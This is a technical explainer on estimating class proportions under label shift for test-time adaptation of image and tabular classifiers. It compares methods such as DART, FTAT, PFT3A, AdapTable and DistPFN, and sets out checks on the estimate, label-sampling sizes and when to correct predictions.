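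Jang and Chung (2025), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, analyse a similar example with four classes arranged in a rectangle. As one class becomes more common, the batch mean moves towards it, and centring pushes its members towards the other classes. The nearest class receives the most of these mistakes, and its share grows fastest as the imbalance increases.

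The same pattern appeared in a network trained on equal numbers of small photographs from ten classes. The network confused aeroplanes with ships, cars with trucks, and cats with dogs, and the common classes lost the most accuracy. The pattern was similar for clean, noisy, blurred and snowy images. Its appearance on clean images shows that a batch-normalised network can violate the assumption behind the confusion-matrix correction even under pure label shift, because the network's error rates depend on the other examples in the batch.

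The table gives average accuracy on corrupted photographs when the most common class has 1, 10 or 100 times as many images as the rarest:

| Method | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.7% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| BNAdapt | 85.2% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| BNAdapt with DART | 85.2% | 84.7% | 85.1% |

The unadapted network's accuracy barely changes with the class shares, which supports using a frozen copy to count predictions. However, corruption has already changed the network's error rates.

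Averaging predictions can also make a batch that is almost all one class look balanced. Jang and Chung built batches in which one of the ten classes was 20, 50 or 5,000 times as common as each of the others, so that it made up 69%, 85% or 99.8% of the images. BNAdapt's accuracy fell from 85.3% with equal shares to 50.0%, 34.6% and 20.3%. The network's average prediction moved away from equal shares at first but came back towards them as the shift became severe, because its predictions for individual images became less confident.

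DART learns before deployment to reverse these mistakes. It forms batches with many different class shares from labelled training data. For each batch, it records the average prediction and the level of confidence, measured as how far individual predictions are from uniform. A small network uses both to choose a matrix and a vector that adjust the logits of every example in the batch. Without the confidence measure, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 81.9% at a ratio of 100, and from 85.2% to 81.8% with balanced classes. Low-confidence predictions therefore contain information about the class shares that an entropy filter would discard.

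In its developers' tests on corrupted ImageNet photographs with the most extreme imbalance, a version of DART designed for many classes raised BNAdapt's accuracy from 3.4% to 8.2%, still well below the unadapted network's 18.1%. DART is also limited because it needs labelled source data and learns from changes in class shares alone, assuming that confusion patterns stay similar when the inputs change as well.

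### Classes absent from training

A classifier must divide its probability among the classes it was trained on. If the test set contains a new disease, the estimated shares of those classes will still add up to 100%, and the new disease will have no share.

Suppose a clinic has 200 patients with pneumonia, 600 healthy patients and 200 with a disease absent from the source data. The model makes confident, correct predictions for half of the pneumonia patients and half of the healthy ones. If it also confidently labels 120 patients with the new disease as pneumonia, counting confident predictions gives a pneumonia share of (100 + 120)/(100 + 120 + 300) = 42%, more than twice the true 20%.

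If no patient with the new disease passes the threshold, the count gives 100/400 = 25%. That is the right share among the 800 patients whose condition the model was trained to recognize, but not among all 1,000.

*Open-set label shift* is the assumption that the known classes keep their input distributions while the target may contain additional classes. Under this assumption, best-bin estimation can help if labelled source data are available. In the favourable case, dividing each class's confident predictions by its source coverage of 50% gives shares of 20% for pneumonia and 60% for healthy, which leaves 20% for the new disease. In the unfavourable case, the same calculation gives 44% and 60%, which total 104% and leave no share for the new disease.

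Training on confident predictions can make the mistake permanent. *Universal Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports that adaptation methods map classes found only in the target to classes shared with the source, and that training then reinforces the error. It uses prior information to reweight the predictions, in a setting where a few target examples have labels. A user with no target labels lacks those examples as evidence that a new class exists.

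### Does the confident subset represent the target or the source?

FTAT and PFT3A, two methods for adapting tabular models, both average a batch's low-entropy predictions but appear to differ in what the average is taken to estimate. Zhou and colleagues, who developed FTAT, treat it as a biased estimate of the target's class shares, while PFT3A reportedly treats it as an estimate of the source prior.

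In their abstract, He and Shi confirm that PFT3A estimates both the source and target priors, and that it aligns "source-like" features with "target-like" ones. They do not state there which examples provide which prior. A third-party summary of He and Shi's paper gives these steps:

1. Split the first batch at an entropy threshold, and call the low-entropy examples source-like and the others target-like.
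2. Average the source-like predictions to estimate the source prior.
3. Average the target-like predictions for a first estimate of the target shares.
4. In each later batch, update the target shares by subtracting a matrix-corrected average of the low-entropy predictions.

If this is accurate, both methods use the same kind of average in prior correction, but FTAT uses it as the target share and multiplies each prediction by it, while PFT3A uses it as the source share and divides each prediction by it.

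The coverage formula supports neither reading in general. Equal coverage and no net mistakes would make FTAT's right, while PFT3A's needs coverages that happen to undo the change in class shares. The blood-marker models give examples of both, with a confidence threshold of 0.95 and pure label shift:

| Case | True source share | True target share | Average of confident predictions | Average of the others |
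|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced source, illness becomes rarer | 50% | 20% | 22.4% | 38.8% |
| Skewed source, illness becomes more common | 20% | 50% | 17.4% | 45.0% |
| Skewed source, no change | 20% | 20% | 6.4% | 33.8% |

In the balanced case, FTAT's reading is nearly right. PFT3A's reading would give a source share of 22.4% and a target share of 38.8%, implying that illness had become more common when it had become rarer. When illness becomes more common after training on a skewed source, PFT3A's reading is close to both true shares, and FTAT's is badly wrong. When nothing changes, both readings are wrong, and PFT3A's would imply a fivefold increase in illness.

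*Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which chooses a few test examples for people to label, reports that low-entropy examples lie close to the source data. In one setting, low-entropy examples gave a loss of 0.56 on the source and 0.80 on the target, while high-entropy examples gave 2.51 and 0.34. These findings help explain why the source-like reading is attractive, but examples can look like the source without having its class shares, as they do under pure label shift.

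*Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) notes that a model biased towards the source's majority classes carries this bias into its target predictions, whatever the target's class shares. It corrects for this by adjusting the model's parameters to an estimated label distribution. Lee and colleagues address the same tendency in TabPFN by reducing the influence of the class shares in its labelled examples. A confident subset can therefore lean towards the source prior even if none of its members especially resemble the source data.

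PFT3A's results do not settle the disagreement. With one type of network, its reported average accuracy over five datasets is 68.6%, compared with 64.3% for FTAT and 60.8% without adaptation. Removing the module that estimates the priors lowers accuracy from 66.2% to 60.5% on HELOC and from 74.1% to 58.3% on the health insurance task. However, on both datasets the positive class is a minority in the source and a majority in the target, as in the only row of the table that favours PFT3A. A fair test would also include a balanced source and a target whose class shares had not changed.

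### A weaker assumption: generalized label shift

Requiring the whole input to keep its distribution within each class is often unrealistic, but the estimate can survive a less demanding condition. Kim and colleagues use a definition of *generalized label shift* in which the inputs may change, but some representation H, computed from them, keeps the same distribution within each class:

p(H|y) = q(H|y) for every class y.

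Suppose each blood test also measures a control substance unrelated to the disease. If a new instrument raises both readings by 0.5, the difference between them does not change. A model that uses only this difference has the same coverage and error rates on both instruments, so a user can correct its count as if ordinary label shift held. If a model uses the raw marker instead, its coverage and error rates may change, and the same correction may give the wrong count.

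ODS, the adaptation method for image streams, relies on generalized label shift for its theoretical guarantee. Kim and colleagues extend the guarantee to sources with unequal class shares. It limits the difference between the original model's error on the source and the corrected model's error on the target:

difference in error ≤ K₁ × (relative error in the estimated class shares) × (worst error rate of any source class) + K₂ × Δ.

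Here Δ is the largest change in the rate at which the model mistakes one class for another, and K₁ and K₂ depend on the number of classes and their shares. If the model uses only a suitable H as input, Δ is zero, and the accuracy of the estimated class shares determines the rest.

The limit quickly becomes useless if the assumption fails. For two classes, K₂ is 1 + 1/(smaller source share), or about 4.9 on HELOC. A ten-point change in one error rate therefore adds 49 points to the limit, and a change of just over 20 points takes it past 100%. Kim and colleagues also observe that the simple corrected model can get worse in practice as errors build up in the estimated class shares.

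Generalized label shift is hard to check because comparing p(H|y) with q(H|y) requires target labels. Without them, a user can only check whether some mixture of the source classes reproduces the overall distribution of H. A mismatch would disprove the assumption, but the assumption can be false even when a mixture matches. For example, Clinic B's three outcomes exactly match a mixture of the source rates that has the wrong illness share, 40%.

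A representation can also meet the condition without being useful. If H is the same number for every patient, its distribution never changes, but it can't be used to tell who is ill. A useful H must be unaffected by the new scanner and still separate the classes.

Training a model to make source and target features look alike does not guarantee such an H. Suppose half of the source and 20% of the target are ill, and training makes the overall distribution of H identical in both. A classifier that takes H as input then predicts illness at the same rate in both, so counting its predictions cannot reveal the lower rate of illness in the target. Centring the blood markers caused a milder form of this error.

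PFT3A could face the same difficulty within a single batch. In their presentation slides, He and Shi describe minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between source-like and target-like features. In the skewed blood-marker example with no shift, 6.4% of the confident patients and 33.8% of the others are ill. Matching the two groups' features would remove some of the difference between ill and healthy patients along with any difference between instruments.

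### What tests of combined shifts measure

Kim and colleagues corrupted the test sets of three tabular tasks in six ways, including adding noise, replacing a random fifth of the entries with values from the source, and selecting people with unusual values in the most important column. AdapTable improved on the unadapted model by more than ten points in every scenario, while other methods gained little. But these test sets already had different class shares from the source, so AdapTable's gains may come from correcting those shares, as they did without corruption. The experiment therefore does not show how the estimate responds to a change in the inputs alone.

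Their test of stronger class imbalance is also hard to interpret. On HELOC, AdapTable raised macro F1 from 32.5 to 59.7. According to the description, classes rare in the source become more common in the test data, but the printed sampling formula does the reverse. With two classes and a stated ratio of 10, it gives the source's common class a weight of 10 and the rare class 5.5, which is a ratio of 1.8 rather than 10. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which shift the code applies.

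Jang and Chung also test adaptation on datasets where both style and class shares change naturally. Adaptation helped greatly on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy rose from 60.7% without adaptation to 72.5% with BNAdapt, and to 76.4% when DART was added. Adaptation made almost no difference on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in several styles, where the corresponding figures were 60.8%, 60.4% and 61.0%.

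They also report that the RLSbench benchmark found that BNAdapt and entropy minimisation performed worse when class shares changed along with the inputs. RLSbench's remedy resamples and reweights the data to balance the classes, but it needs the training and test data at the same time, so a hospital that receives only a finished model could not use it.

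## Checking the estimate and deciding whether to act on it

Without target labels, nobody can prove that an estimate of the class shares is right, but several checks can show that it is wrong. The easiest checks use only the model's predictions, and others need labelled source data. Detecting every kind of change in the inputs requires target labels.

### Repeat the count at several thresholds

A user can repeat the confident count at several thresholds, starting with no threshold. If coverage is equal across classes and the mistakes cancel at every threshold, each class's share of the count changes only by chance. A steady drift in the shares therefore means that coverage is unequal or that mistakes distort some of the counts.

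The drift does not show which end of the curve to trust, because a stricter threshold moved the count towards the true share in the balanced blood-marker example and away from it in the skewed one.

Small batches can also hide a drift. With 512 patients in the balanced example, the difference between the counts at 0.70 and 0.95 has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the real difference is only 4.6 points. Pooling several batches reduces the standard error.

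A flat curve proves very little, because the count also stays constant when coverage falls in the same proportion for every class. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are ill and every confident prediction is correct:

| Threshold | Coverage of the ill | Coverage of the healthy | Ill patients kept | Healthy patients kept | Estimated share of ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50% | 80% | 150 | 560 | 21.1% |
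| Medium | 25% | 40% | 75 | 280 | 21.1% |
| Strict | 10% | 16% | 30 | 112 | 21.1% |

All three estimates are nine points too low. If the model also classified the uncertain patients correctly, the count without a threshold would be 30%, but the user could easily assume that it dropped to 21% because the filter removed false alarms.

Even a curve that is flat from the start can give the wrong estimate. If 90 of the 300 ill patients look exactly like healthy ones, then 210 patients look ill and 790 look healthy. A filter that keeps the same fraction of both groups gives an estimate of 21% ill at every threshold, although the true share is 30%.

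### Compare the count with other estimators

Expectation–maximisation (EM) needs the source prior and calibrated probabilities, while the confusion-matrix correction needs labelled source data. Because these requirements differ, a disagreement between the two methods can help identify its cause. The table gives their results in very large samples. The second row uses the overconfident version of the skewed model, and the other rows use the balanced model.

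| Situation | Confident count at 0.95 | EM | Confusion matrix | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the class shares change | 21.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20% |
| The model is also overconfident | 25.9% | 39% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Only patients with a marker above zero arrive | 100% | 100% | 123% | 84.1% |
| The class shares change and the instrument reads 0.5 too high | 47.8% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 20% |

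If only the confident count differs from the other estimates, unequal coverage is the likely reason. A gap between EM and the confusion matrix suggests poor calibration, a change in the inputs or both, and an estimated share above 100% in a large sample rules out label shift. EM and the confusion matrix can also agree and both be wrong, because both assume that each class looks the same as before. In the last row, they agree to within a percentage point, but both give twice the true share.

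Some disagreement between EM and the confusion-matrix correction is due to chance. Both use the same patients, so their errors are strongly correlated. In the skewed example with 512 patients, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of only about two points, so a gap of more than four points would deserve investigation.

### Measure coverage and error on labelled source data

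The user can measure coverage on labelled source examples that the model did not train on. For each class, the user calculates what fraction of examples pass the chosen threshold and checks which classes the model assigns to those that pass. If 16% of ill patients and 59% of healthy ones pass, as in the skewed example, the user should correct the count before relying on it.

The rarest class usually limits the precision. With 50 labelled ill patients, a coverage of 16% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 6% and 26%.

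These rates also provide a quick test of label shift. Under label shift, the share of target patients who pass is a weighted average of the class coverages, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. If 70% of a large target batch passed in the skewed example, no mix of ill and healthy patients could produce that rate, so something other than the class shares must have changed, such as the inputs or the model.

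### Rehearse the shift

A user can also create label shifts artificially, by drawing samples with known class shares from the labelled source data and running the whole procedure on each. For the skewed model at a confidence of 0.95, the results would centre on these values:

| True share of ill | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident count | 1.2% | 5.0% | 16.4% | 39.8% |

This shows the bias without any theory. If each sample is as large as a real target batch, the spread of the results also shows the random error.

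With two classes, the user can step through the possible shares. With more classes, researchers often use *Dirichlet sampling*, which generates random lists of shares that add up to one. It draws a random positive number for each class from a gamma distribution with shape parameter α, then divides each number by the total. A few classes tend to dominate when α is small, and the shares become more equal as α grows. For ten classes, each share averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points when α is 0.1, 9 when α is 1 and 3 when α is 10.

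Zhang and colleagues drew 50 sets of shares at each value of α. They sampled images without replacement, because drawing the same image repeatedly gives less robust results. This limits the sample size. With 200 ill and 800 healthy patients, for example, a sample that is 80% ill can contain at most 250 people.

Their CIFAR-10 results show why a rehearsal should match both the expected shift and the available labels. With 1,000 labelled validation images, the mean squared errors in the class weights, multiplied by 1,000, were:

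| Method | α = 0.1 (large shifts) | α = 1 | α = 10 (small shifts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 53.2 | 9.78 | 1.41 |
| RLLS, uncalibrated | 6.07 | 5.42 | 3.38 |
| EM, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.97 | 3.72 | 3.94 |
| LEIP, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 3.83 | 2.28 | 2.12 |

Under the smallest shifts, the plain count beat every correction tested, probably because the corrections added more noise than the bias they removed. But with 4,000 validation images, every correction beat the plain count. A user with few labels and a small expected shift may therefore do better without a correction.

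Resampling creates pure label shift, so it cannot show how a new scanner would affect the estimate. It also preserves the mix of patients within each class. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated data with four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training examples. When all four were equally common in the test data, TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was about 31% in the worst group. If the user knows of such groups, the rehearsal should vary their shares too.

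### Test whether any mixture of source classes fits

Under label shift, the distribution of predictions on the target set must be a mixture of the source distributions for each class. We can find the mixture that fits best and test whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce. The test needs more groups of predictions than there are classes, so with two classes we can divide the predictions into four groups.

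Suppose 20% of 512 patients are ill and the instrument reads 0.5 too high. The best mixture for the balanced blood-marker model is 41.6% ill, and it fits badly:

| Outcome | Expected from the best mixture | Typical observed count |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently ill (at least 0.95) | 70 | 62 |
| Probably ill | 157 | 160 |
| Probably healthy | 189 | 222 |
| Confidently healthy (at least 0.95) | 97 | 68 |

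A chi-squared test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. Here the total is about 15. With four outcomes and one fitted share, pure label shift would produce a total above 6 only 5% of the time, so this result is grounds for rejecting label shift. With 100 patients, the total would typically be too small for a clear result. The test also assumes the source rates are exact, so with few source labels it will produce false alarms unless the user accounts for error in those rates.

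A good fit can't establish label shift. Clinic B's outcomes fitted a mixture with 40% ill patients perfectly, although the true share was 20%.

### Label a random sample of the target

Labeling a random sample of 50 patients from Clinic B would usually be enough to expose an estimate that is off by 20 percentage points. If the true share of ill patients were 20%, the sample would contain ten of them on average. If it were 40%, the sample would contain ten or fewer only about 0.2% of the time.

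Estimating the share precisely takes more. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus m, the number of labels is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the true share. For an interval of ±5 percentage points:

| True share | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | 385 | 323 | 246 | 139 |

Since the share is unknown beforehand, labeling 385 examples is the safe choice. If the target contains only 1,000 examples, about 278 labels are enough, because the sample covers so much of the target. An interval of ±5 points is too wide for a class with a 5% share, and narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 457 labels.

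The sample must come from the whole target. Labels from the confident subset alone would show how accurate those predictions are but not what the filter left out. If the target is a stream, the sample should also cover the whole period the estimate describes.

### Combine a few labels with many predictions

*Prediction-powered inference* makes those labels go further. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average prediction on a large unlabelled sample. They then subtract the average error that the same model makes on a small labelled sample:

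estimated share = average of f over the unlabelled data − average of (f − Y) over the labelled data,

where f is the predicted probability of the class, and Y is 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the balanced blood-marker model gives an average probability of illness of 33.5% on thousands of unlabelled patients. A doctor then examines 200 random patients from the same clinic and finds 43 ill, or 21.5%. The model's average on those 200 is 35%, which is 13.5 points too high. Subtracting 13.5 from 33.5 gives an estimate of 20%. This is lower than 21.5% because the 200 patients happened to have slightly higher predictions than the full group.

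The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N),

with n labelled and N unlabelled examples. When N is very large, only the variation in the model's errors matters. Biased predictions do not bias the estimate, but better predictions reduce the number of labels needed. For ±5 points in the blood-marker example with 20% ill:

| Predictions used | Labels needed |
|---|---|
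| None | 246 |
| Top classes | 230 |
| Original probabilities | 145 |
| Probabilities after prior correction with the true shares | 126 |

Replacing each probability with a whole vote loses most of the benefit.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the idea on real datasets. Their method needed 189 labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, while using labels alone required 449. For a question about deforestation in the Amazon, it needed 21 labels instead of 35. They also built intervals by treating the predictions as true labels, and in every application those intervals did not contain the true value.

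The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, which is not true of labelled source data under label shift. The balanced model has an average error of zero on its source, so using source labels would leave the estimate at 33.5%. With enough data, the interval would be very narrow and exclude the true 20%.

### Confidence intervals without target labels

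To obtain an interval from source labels, the user has to assume label shift. Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, start from the confusion-matrix correction and allow for error in every number that enters it:

1. Calculate an interval for each entry of the confusion matrix from the labelled source data.
2. Calculate an interval for the share of each predicted class in the target.
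3. Solve the equations for the class weights, carrying the lower and upper limits through every step.

The final intervals contain all the true weights with a chosen probability if label shift and the other conditions for the confusion-matrix correction hold. Ten classes require 110 starting intervals, and each must be wide enough for all 110 to contain their true values at once with that probability.

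We can apply the same idea to the two-class formula. Suppose we have labelled data from 200 ill and 800 healthy patients for the skewed model, and it classifies a third of 512 target patients as ill. The corrected share is 50%. Taking the worst combination of the three limits gives an interval from about 34% to 70%. If we treat the three errors as independent and combine their variances, the interval is 41% to 59%. Both intervals are much wider than the one we would get by labelling 385 random target patients.

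Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, aim for the smallest possible variance. They use a rough guess of how the label distribution changed to get a consistent estimate, then use that to get an efficient one. They note that the original work on prediction-powered inference also covers label shift, but only for discrete labels such as classes, and does not address efficiency.

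All these intervals depend on each class looking the same as before. At Clinic B, more data would narrow them around the incorrect estimate of 40% and make the user more confident in it.

### Does correcting the predictions help?

Correcting a classifier with an accurate estimate may not improve it. Zhou and colleagues report that, with a simple neural network, FTAT raised accuracy on all six of their datasets but lowered balanced accuracy by more than five points on two of them.

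We can recover the recalls from the two accuracies and the share of positive examples, which is 63.6% for health insurance and about 58% for hypertension:

| Task | Model | Recall, positive | Recall, negative | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | Unadapted | 53% | 89% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| Health insurance | FTAT | 91% | 39% | 72.4% | 65.3% |
| Hypertension | Unadapted | 44% | 79% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
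| Hypertension | FTAT | 91% | 22% | 62.2% | 56.4% |

On both tasks, FTAT found many more of the positives and mislabelled many more of the negatives. Its accuracy on hypertension was only about four points higher than labelling everyone positive would have achieved.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Among 1,000 people in the health insurance task, FTAT removed about 247 missed positives and added about 180 false alarms. The change is worthwhile unless a false alarm is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a missed positive. For hypertension, the break-even ratio is about 1.1.

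These results come from the whole of FTAT, which also updates the model and combines several versions of it. Removing only the class-share module lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on HELOC and 0.8 on DIABETE, and lowered balanced accuracy by about one point on each, so the module helped slightly on both measures on these two datasets. The accuracy drop on HELOC is barely larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.1 points. Zhou and colleagues do not report this test for health insurance or hypertension, so we can't tell how much of the trade-off the class-share module caused.

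Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off under the largest shifts they tested. Correcting the predictions raised accuracy slightly, but average recall dropped "by a significant margin". Under smaller shifts, accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that current ways of adapting a classifier to new class shares do not work consistently.

### Why balanced accuracy can fall when the estimate is right

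The same trade-off appears in the blood-marker example even with a perfect estimate. For the balanced model and a target in which 20% of patients are ill, correcting with the true shares raises accuracy from 84.1% to 88.8% but lowers balanced accuracy from 84.1% to 78.8%. Recall rises from 84% to 95% for healthy patients and falls from 84% to 62% for ill ones.

Prior correction favours the common class when the evidence is ambiguous, because that guess is more often right. This reduces total mistakes but increases mistakes on the rare class. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, so the correction lowers it. A user who wants the highest balanced accuracy should correct to equal class shares, which requires the source prior but no estimate of the target prior.

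When the costs are known, the better approach is to correct the probabilities first and then choose the decision threshold. The lowest expected cost comes from predicting illness when

corrected probability of illness > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.20. In this example, applying that threshold to the corrected probabilities gives the same decisions as applying a threshold of 0.50 to the uncorrected ones. The corrected probabilities are still useful to a doctor who needs to know each patient's risk.

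A rough estimate is often enough to improve accuracy. In the same example, correcting with classify and count's 29.5% gives an accuracy of 88.2%, close to the 88.8% from correcting with the true share, and any estimate between about 3% and 50% is better than no correction. An estimate on the wrong side of the source prior lowers accuracy. In the skewed example, where illness rises from 20% to 50%, correcting with the confident count of 16.4% lowers it from 78.8% to 76.9%. Higher accuracy is therefore good evidence that the estimate moved in the right direction, but not that it is precise.

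### Applying only part of the correction

AdapTable, the method of Kim and colleagues, limits the damage from a bad estimate by averaging each calibrated prediction with its prior-corrected version.

Leaving aside AdapTable's calibration, suppose the balanced model gives a patient a 70% probability of illness. If 20% of the target population is ill, full correction lowers that probability to 37%. Averaging the original and corrected probabilities gives 53%, so the prediction stays "ill". At this target share, averaging reverses "ill" predictions only when the original probability is below 67%, whereas full correction reverses those below 80%. For two-class problems, averaging produces the same decisions as using the square root of the odds ratio in the correction.

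The compromise works well in the blood-marker example. It gives an accuracy of 87.7% and a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, so it keeps more than three quarters of the gain in accuracy with about a quarter of the loss in balanced accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also applied AdapTable to CatBoost, a model built from decision trees. Balanced accuracy rose on five of six datasets, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points on HELOC to 12.8 points on childhood lead exposure, and fell by 0.8 points on voting. These results are for AdapTable as a whole, but they show that correcting for class shares doesn't have to lower balanced accuracy.

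### Adjusting predictions without estimating the shares

DistPFN, the method that Seunghan Lee developed for TabPFN, avoids the estimate altogether. In a presentation of the method, Lee lists dependence on an estimated test distribution as a limitation of earlier methods. DistPFN instead rescales each prediction using that prediction itself. According to a third-party summary of Lee's paper, the formula is

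adjusted probability of class c ∝ p̂(c)² / p(c),

where p̂(c) is TabPFN's probability and p(c) is the class's share of the labelled examples supplied to it. A variant, DistPFN-T, varies the strength of the adjustment according to how far the prediction differs from those shares.

With two classes, the formula squares the predicted odds and divides the result by the prior odds. If 20% of the labelled patients are ill, the prior odds are 0.25. A patient with a 40% predicted probability of illness has odds of 0.67, which become 0.67²/0.25 = 1.78, or a probability of 64%. The method would predict illness for anyone whose original predicted probability is above 33%, rather than 50%.

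That cut-off stays at 33% whatever the target's shares are. Applying the formula to the skewed blood-marker model would raise accuracy from 78.8% to 82.7% when half the target is ill, but lower it from 88.8% to 87.7% when the ill share is still 20%. With a balanced source, the formula would not change any decisions.

Seunghan Lee nevertheless reports substantial improvements under label shift on more than 250 datasets, and strong performance without it. TabPFN's own errors may explain the difference. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) finds that TabPFN is well calibrated when its labelled examples are balanced, but grows more biased towards the majority class as they become less balanced. A fixed adjustment towards the minority would then help even when the class shares have not changed. The paper suggests moving the decision threshold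 can be enough.

In the summary's comparison, correcting TabPFN with EM or black-box shift estimation helped under label shift. Without label shift, these corrections lowered accuracy by 1.7 and 1.3 points respectively, while DistPFN did not lower it. These numbers are only a rough guide because the summary's headline figures don't match its table, but they are a reason to check for a shift before correcting for one.

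DistPFN's output is unsuitable for counting confident predictions. It squares the odds, which makes predictions more extreme. With balanced labelled examples, a probability of 0.61 becomes 0.71 and passes FTAT's threshold. It is better to count TabPFN's original predictions.

### Checklist

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Use the confident count | Source labels show similar coverage for every class and few confident mistakes. The rehearsal gives an acceptable error at plausible class shares. Other estimators agree within sampling error, some mixture of source classes fits, and nothing suggests that the inputs changed. |
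| Correct the count first | Coverage or error rates differ between classes, but label shift is plausible and a mixture fits. Use the confusion matrix with enough source labels, or EM with a calibrated model. Keep the plain count if the rehearsal shows that correction adds more error than it removes. |
| Collect target labels | No mixture fits, the estimators disagree, or the estimate falls outside 0–100% by more than chance allows. Also do this after a new scanner or a change in how patients arrive, when a new class may be present, or when neither the source prior nor source labels are available. Start with 50 random labels to catch a large error, and plan for 385 to reach ±5 points. |
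| Correct individual predictions | The interval for the target share excludes the source prior, and the corrected decisions reduce the cost of mistakes. If the direction of the shift is clear but its size is not, apply only part of the correction. |
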